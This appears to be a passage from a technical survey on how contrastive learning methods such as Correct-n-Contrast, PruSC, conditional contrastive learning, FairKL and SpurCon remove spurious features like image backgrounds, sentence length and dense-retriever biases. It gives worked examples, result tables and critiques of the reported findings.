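Suppose a duck in a field has the representation (0.1, −1), where the first coordinate represents the bird and the second the background. The prompt "waterbird" has the representation (1, 1), because captions have linked the two features, and "landbird" has (−1, −1). The inner products are −0.9 for waterbird and 0.9 for landbird, so the classifier wrongly picks landbird. Setting the background coordinate to zero changes the image's representation to (0.1, 0). The scores are then 0.1 for waterbird and −0.1 for landbird, so the classifier picks waterbird.

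RoboShot needs no labels or training. Adila and colleagues report an average gain of about 16 points in worst-group accuracy over nine image and text tasks. The method depends on the language model naming the right feature, and on the text direction matching how the image encoder represents that feature. It would be hard to use against camera traces because few captions describe them.

### Sentences of the same length

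Text encoders can also learn shortcuts, such as sentence length. SimCSE (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) creates a positive pair by passing the same sentence through a language model twice. The two views differ only because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Both views therefore have the same length, while a random negative usually has a different one.

An encoder can greatly reduce the loss using sentence length alone. Suppose sentences come in 20 equally common lengths and each anchor has 63 negatives. An encoder that can't distinguish the candidates has a loss of ln 64 ≈ 4.16. One that uses only length, at a low temperature, has a loss of about 1.32, so it removes about two thirds of the loss without using word meaning. SimCSE starts from a language model that already represents meaning, so a complete collapse is unlikely, but the encoder may still rate two sentences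 as too similar because they are equally long.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021) address this in *ESimCSE* by repeating a few random words in one of the two copies, which changes its length but hardly affects its meaning. Combined with a queue of extra negatives, the repetition improved agreement with human similarity ratings by about two points on average. An augmentation does break the shortcut here, because the developer made the pairs and could see what they shared.

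### What dense retrievers prefer

A dense retriever encodes queries and documents separately and returns the documents whose representations are closest to the query's. Its training pairs may come from real searches or from the documents themselves. Contriever, for example, trains on pairs of passages cut at random from the same document. Such passages tend to share names and exact phrases, so matching words is an easy way to find the positive. If the positives in a search dataset usually give the answer near the beginning, an encoder can also do well using little of the remaining text.

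*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested for such preferences with controlled pairs of documents. Annotators had marked the sentences in the dataset that support each fact, so the researchers could vary one property at a time and know which document contained the answer. The retrievers, including Contriever, favoured shorter documents, those that mentioned the subject early or repeatedly, and those that used the same form of a name as the query.

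The preferences were much more damaging in combination. When a document without the answer had all these advantages, the retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. A retriever with no preference would have chosen it half the time. The researchers built these documents to be as misleading as possible, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary searches fail. But the errors can carry over to language models that use the results. A language model performed 34% worse with the documents the retrievers preferred than with no documents.

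## Choosing pairs with labels to remove a spurious feature

A contrastive encoder learns to ignore whatever differs within its positive pairs and to use whatever separates an anchor from its negatives. A developer with labels can therefore remove a spurious feature by choosing the pairs. For example, to make the encoder ignore the backgrounds in bird images, they can use birds of the same type on the other background as positives, and birds of the other type on the same background as negatives. Methods that need no labels, such as learning-speed sampling (see the section on simplicity bias) and LateTVG (see the section on augmentations), must assume something about which feature is unwanted.

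### A batch of four images

Suppose a batch contains a duck on a lake, a duck in a field, a sparrow by a lake and a sparrow in a wood. These four images form six pairs:

| Pair | Same bird type | Same background | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on lake, duck in field | Yes | No | Pulled together |
| Sparrow by lake, sparrow in wood | Yes | No | Pulled together |
| Duck on lake, sparrow by lake | No | Yes | Pushed apart |
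| Duck in field, sparrow in wood | No | Yes | Pushed apart |
| Duck on lake, sparrow in wood | No | No | Not compared |
| Duck in field, sparrow by lake | No | No | Not compared |

The last two pairs differ in both respects, so an encoder could separate them by background alone, and training on them would reward it for doing so.

Suppose the anchor is the duck on the lake, the temperature is 0.5, and the encoder records only the background. The anchor's similarity is −1 to the positive (the duck in the field) and 1 to the negative (the sparrow by the lake), so the loss is ln(1 + e⁴) ≈ 4.02. An encoder that records only the bird type has a loss of ln(1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.02.

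Ordinary supervised contrastive learning rarely makes this comparison, because about 95% of the waterbirds in the training set are on water. A typical positive for the duck on the lake is a gull at sea, and a typical negative is a sparrow in a wood. Both encoders then have a loss of 0.02, so training does not favor the one that records the bird.

### Correct-n-Contrast

Few datasets have a background label for every image. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, work around this with a second network. An ordinary classifier tends to rely on the spurious feature, so its predictions can stand in for the missing labels. The method has four steps:

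1. Train a classifier on the class labels, with a strong penalty on large weights or only a few passes through the data, so that it does not memorise the rare images.
2. Use its prediction for each training image as a label for the background. An image that it classifies as a waterbird counts as showing water. Alternatively, sort the images into as many clusters as there are classes, based on the classifier's representations. This worked better.
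3. For each anchor, draw positives with the same class but a different prediction, and negatives with a different class but the same prediction.
4. Train a new network on these batches. Its loss is λ times the supervised contrastive loss plus (1 − λ) times the ordinary classification loss, where λ is between 0 and 1.

If the first classifier relies entirely on the background, it labels both lake images "waterbird" and the other two "landbird". Step 3 then selects exactly the pairs in the table above.

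SimCLR and similar methods place a small network between the encoder and the loss, which lets the encoder keep information that the loss would discard. Correct-n-Contrast leaves this network out because the aim is to remove information from the encoder itself. Adding it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 88.5% to 82.4%.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how they chose the pairs. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

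| Choice of pairs | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Positives and negatives by class only | 62.3 | 61.5 |
| Positives as in step 3, negatives by class only | 82.2 | 79.2 |
| Positives as in step 3, negatives by prediction only | 86.1 | 75.0 |
| Both as in step 3 | 88.5 | 88.8 |

The first row is ordinary supervised contrastive learning, which did no better on Waterbirds than a standard classifier (62.6%). Most of the improvement on Waterbirds therefore came from the choice of positives. The full method reduced the information that a linear probe could extract about the background by more than 99% compared with the first row. On CelebA, it reduced the information about gender by only a little over half, although the gain in worst-group accuracy was about as large as on Waterbirds.

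### The bound on the worst group

Zhang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about representations within a class. For two groups in class y, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, take the average distance between the representations of an image from one group and an image from the other. Let D(y) be the largest such average over all pairs of groups in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ,

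worst-group loss(y) − average loss(y) ≤ B·C₁·D(y) + max_g C₂·√(8 ln(m/δ) / n_g)

where m is the number of groups in the class and n_g is the number of training images in group g. The theorem assumes that:

- the final classifier is linear, with a weight matrix of norm at most B;
- the loss changes by at most C₁ times the change in the classifier's outputs;
- the loss is between 0 and C₂;
- every group has at least one training image.

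If images from two groups have similar representations, a linear classifier with weights of limited size gives them similar outputs and therefore similar losses. The average loss for the class is a weighted mean of its groups' losses, so the worst group's loss cannot be far above that average. The last term accounts for the difference between the training images and new ones.

This bound is a reason to align the groups, but it is a weak guarantee. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so with two groups and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.73·C₂. Even with perfect alignment, the bound therefore allows a gap of 73% of the largest possible loss. Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the model was chosen independently of the images, but the proof applies it to a network trained on them. Finally, the bound concerns only the gap, which would be zero even for a useless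 encoder that gave every image the same representation.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues confirms that alignment alone is not enough. They trained a version without negatives that directly minimised the distance between positives. On Waterbirds, this distance was almost two thirds smaller than with the full method, but worst-group accuracy fell from 88.5% to 82.3%. The 82.3% figure assumes that the average and worst-group accuracies for this version are swapped in the paper's table. They probably are, because the table gives it a higher worst-group accuracy than average accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA, which is impossible.

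### Results with and without group labels

The next table compares worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on four datasets. The coloured digits have five classes, and the colour matches the class in 99.5% of the training images. GEORGE clusters a first network's representations and then runs group DRO on the clusters.

| Method | Group labels in training | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
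|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | No | 0.0 | 62.6 | 47.7 | 58.6 |
| GEORGE | No | 76.4 | 76.2 | 54.9 | – |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.5 | 83.8 | 81.5 | 69.3 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | No | 77.4 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 78.5 | 89.9 | 88.9 | 69.8 |

Correct-n-Contrast comes within about a point of group DRO on average. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues compare it with Just Train Twice on CelebA. This makes the gain look larger than it is, because PGI, another method that doesn't use group labels in training, had already reached 85.3%. On CivilComments, Correct-n-Contrast did slightly worse than Just Train Twice on the worst group and much worse on average (81.7% against 91.1%).

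When Zhang and colleagues replaced the first model's predictions with the true labels, the method beat group DRO by an average of 0.9 points across the three image datasets, but the difference on each dataset was within the variation between runs. A developer with even a small balanced set could instead retrain only the last layer, which did about as well in experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues.

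### When the first model is a poor guide

To see how much the method depends on the first model, Zhang and colleagues started from the true colour labels of the digits and replaced some of them at random. With no labels replaced, worst-group accuracy was 80.6%. It fell to 76.5% when they replaced 1% of the labels, 61.3% with 10% and 53.2% with 25%. The accuracy of Just Train Twice fell further, from 78.4% to 43.6%.

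Only 0.5% of the training images are conflicting examples, so a 1% rate of random errors creates more false conflicting examples than there are real ones. Many of the positives chosen for having a different colour then have the same colour as the anchor.

The accuracy of the first model can therefore be misleading. On Waterbirds, its predictions matched the background 94.7% of the time. If Zhang and colleagues measured this on the training images, it doesn't show that the model relied on the background, because a perfect bird classifier would match the background in 95% of them. Such a classifier would be useless for choosing pairs, because it would never give two birds of the same type different predictions and step 3 would find no positives.

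This is a practical problem because large networks can fit every training image, including the rare ones, so the first model has to underfit by the right amount. Zhang and colleagues chose the version of it with the largest gap between average and worst-group accuracy on the validation set, then chose the final model by its worst-group accuracy on the same set. Both choices need group labels, so the method does without them only for the training images. The same is true of three newer methods compared in *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024). Four of the five correction methods in the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* need group labels.

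Le and colleagues' own method, PruSC, does not need group labels or the first model's mistakes. It uses a trained classifier's representations to sort the training images into eight clusters. Positives have the same class as the anchor but come from other clusters, while negatives come from the anchor's cluster, whatever their class. PruSC then learns which half of the network's weights to keep, and fine-tunes the smaller network on a class-balanced sample from across the clusters.

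| Method, worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | Skin images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 49.7 | 34.4 |
| DCWP (pruning based on mistakes) | 66.4 | 73.2 | 45.1 |
| PruSC | 82.5 | 89.7 | 75.1 |
| New last layer, with group labels | 91.5 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

In the skin images, nearly half of the benign cases have a coloured patch beside them and none of the malignant ones do. Le and colleagues tested for the shortcut by adding patches to malignant images. PruSC may have learned to ignore the patches from the benign cases, since some have patches and others don't. The method in the last row had an advantage on this dataset, because the researchers also added artificial examples of malignant cases with patches to its training data.

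PruSC works less well on Waterbirds, where it falls nine points short of last-layer retraining. It also relies on the clusters following the spurious feature, as they did on CelebA, where each cluster was about as uniform in attributes such as gender and age as in hair colour. An encoder that clustered birds by species would give PruSC little information about the spurious feature.

### Drawing negatives with the same attribute

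When every item has a label for the unwanted attribute, a developer can skip the first model. *Conditional Contrastive Learning* (Tsai, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses these attribute labels but no class labels. The positive is another view of the same item, as in SimCLR, but all the negatives have the same attribute value as the anchor. In a batch of photographs that all show water, the model cannot use the water to identify the positive.

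For each attribute value z, the loss averages

−log [ exp(f(xᵢ, yᵢ)) / ( (1/n) Σⱼ exp(f(xᵢ, yⱼ)) ) ]

over n positive pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) that all have that value, where f is the similarity divided by the temperature. Another batch uses another value. Minimising the loss maximises a lower bound on I(X; Y | Z), the information that two views share beyond the attribute. A stronger version also gives z to the small network that computes f. The method deliberately brings about the suppression described in Robinson and colleagues' second proposition.

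In practice, drawing negatives from the same speaker only partly suppressed information about the speaker's identity. On English speech from 251 speakers, it lowered a linear probe's accuracy at identifying the speaker from 93.4% to 71.2%, still far above chance. Accuracy at recognising speech sounds rose slightly, from 63.6% to 64.3%.

Choosing pairs with labels worked better in a test with three image collections. An encoder trained on all three together did worse than encoders trained on each alone, perhaps because it could rule out many negatives just by recognising which collection they came from. Drawing each image's negatives from its own collection removed that shortcut.

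| Training, accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | SUN397 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each collection alone | 92.7 | 53.4 | 70.9 |
| All three, ordinary negatives | 91.1 | 50.4 | 68.2 |
| All three, negatives from the same collection | 93.5 | 57.5 | 74.6 |

In predicting income from census data, conditioning on gender reduced the difference in average predictions between men and women from 0.23 to 0.06, but an earlier non-contrastive method had already reached 0.07.

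### Making distances independent of the attribute

In *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues (2022) use both class and attribute labels. They point out that an encoder can satisfy the contrastive loss and still be biased. For an image of a duck on a lake, the nearest image might be another duck on a lake, followed by a duck in a field, a sparrow by a lake and a sparrow in a wood. Every duck is closer than every sparrow, as the loss requires, but the background still affects the distances.

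The standard supervised contrastive loss also tries to pull all positives to a single point, which is the class collapse described earlier. Barbano and colleagues suspect that training then concentrates on the positives that are easiest to align, those with the same background. Their version compares each positive only with the negatives:

−Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢ⁺) / ( exp(sᵢ⁺ − ε) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ⁻) ) ]

Here ε sets a margin between positives and negatives. They add a penalty, FairKL, that makes distances to positives with the same background follow the same distribution as distances to positives with a different one. If the two sets of distances have means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the penalty is

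½ [ (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)/σ₂² − ln(σ₁²/σ₂²) − 1 ]

With means of 0.2 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for both, the penalty is 4.5. With equal means but standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, it is 0.32. An earlier method called EnD compares only the means, so it would make no correction in the second case. The same kind of penalty applies to negatives.

They tested this on handwritten digits whose background colour corresponded to the digit in most training images. The table shows percentage accuracy on test images without this correlation.

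| Training images with matching colour | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary classification loss | 11.8 | 62.5 | 79.5 | 90.8 |
| New contrastive loss | 33.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 91.2 |
| EnD | 59.5 | 82.7 | 94.0 | 94.8 |
| Classification loss with FairKL | 79.9 | 93.9 | 94.9 | 95.9 |
| New contrastive loss with FairKL | 90.5 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 97.9 |

Most of the gain comes from the penalty, which also works with an ordinary classification loss. The contrastive loss helps much only when almost every image fits the spurious correlation.

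The method's advantage over earlier methods was smaller on photographs. On CIFAR-10 images with corruptions correlated with the class, it reached 33.3% accuracy when 0.5% of images went against this correlation, compared with 30.0% for the best competitor. When 5% did, its accuracy was slightly lower than the best competitor's, at 50.7% against 51.1%. On faces where age correlated with gender, it reached 64.8%, compared with 63.9%.

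*Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (2021) applies a related approach to text, adding a contrastive term for a protected attribute to the contrastive term for the class. Zheng and colleagues object that methods like EnD and FairKL correct only a bias that someone has identified in advance. Barbano and colleagues partly avoid this by using a network limited to local features to estimate texture bias in ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on a set of difficult photographs then rose from 30.5% to 35.7%.

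### When the attribute carries real information

When a duck in a distant photograph is little more than a silhouette, the water under it is good evidence that it is a waterbird. An encoder that no longer represents the background can't use that evidence. Losing such evidence may explain part of the drop in average accuracy with Correct-n-Contrast, from 97.3% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 89.9% on CelebA. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether the correlation will hold where people use the encoder. Tsai and colleagues also warn that conditioning on a variable the task needs can reduce performance.

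A more serious problem arises if a developer requires the representation to contain no information about the attribute. Suppose water and land backgrounds are equally common, and bird and background agree in 95% of photographs. A classifier using such a representation must predict "waterbird" equally often on both backgrounds. But 95% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 5% of those on land, so the classifier will be wrong at least 45% of the time, however often it predicts "waterbird". Removing all information about the background would therefore remove most of the information about the bird as well.

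Zhang and colleagues tested a method with a similar aim. It trains an encoder so that a second network cannot predict an image's background, with the first model's predictions serving as background labels. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 37.4%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the method aligned the backgrounds without regard to class.

Correct-n-Contrast and FairKL avoid this conflict because they compare backgrounds within a class, which still allows waterbirds and landbirds to have different representations. Conditional contrastive learning has no class labels, so it cannot make this comparison. In the ideal case of Robinson and colleagues' proposition, the encoder would suppress the background completely, and the 55% limit would apply. Tsai and colleagues did not test a correlation this strong, so conditional contrastive learning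 is safest for attributes that have little to do with the task, such as the speaker when the task is to recognise speech sounds.

### SpurCon: a few marked examples in medical images

Medical experts can often name the spurious feature but don't have time to label it in every image. *SpurCon* uses ten labeled images per group, or 40 for two classes and a feature that is either present or absent, to infer the remaining labels as described earlier. The inferred labels had an area under the ROC curve (where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect) of 97.3% for medical devices in chest X-rays, 95.4% for backgrounds in Waterbirds and 80.9% for rulers in skin images.

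The encoder, CLIP or its medical counterpart BiomedCLIP, stays frozen. SpurCon trains a small network on its outputs with a supervised contrastive loss in which some positives count more than others:

- Images of the same patient and class that differ in the spurious feature have a weight of 4.
- Images of the same patient and class with the same spurious feature have a weight of 2.
- Images of the same class from different patients have a weight of 1.

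Two X-rays of one patient, one with a chest tube and one without, are close to an ideal pair because much of the rest of the image stays the same. In a test on artificial images with true labels, weighting all positives equally gave a worst-group accuracy of 60.3%. Ranking the three sets of positives, with the most weight on pairs that differ in the spurious feature, raised it to 80.7%.

The table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on real data. The X-ray task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the skin task is to detect cancer.

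| Method | Waterbirds | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear classifier | 58.1 | 35.6 | 0.0 |
| Linear classifier, groups reweighted | 79.4 | 71.0 | 58.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.5 | 57.3 | 51.0 |
| New last layer | 82.2 | 58.6 | 26.9 |
| SpurCon | 87.1 | 73.0 | 65.0 |

The most informative comparison is with the second row, which uses the same frozen encoder and inferred labels as SpurCon but just gives rare groups more weight when fitting a linear classifier. On the X-rays, this method accounts for 35 of the 37 points gained, and contrastive training adds the other two. Contrastive training adds more on the skin images, but the smallest test group there has just 27 images, so one image can change that group's accuracy by almost four points.

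The other comparisons are less fair. Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining used an ImageNet network instead of CLIP or BiomedCLIP, and last-layer retraining also used inferred group labels instead of true ones. Waterbirds has no patients, so SpurCon used the bird's species instead, which gave it information about the core feature that most competing methods don't have.

SpurCon tolerates some mistakes by the expert, probably because averaging several examples dilutes each mistake. Corrupting 10% of the marked skin images lowered worst-group accuracy only from 65.0% to 64.0%, and corrupting 20% lowered it to 58.9%. Corrupting 20% of the inferred labels instead lowered it to 54.7%, below what the reweighted linear classifier achieved with the original labels.
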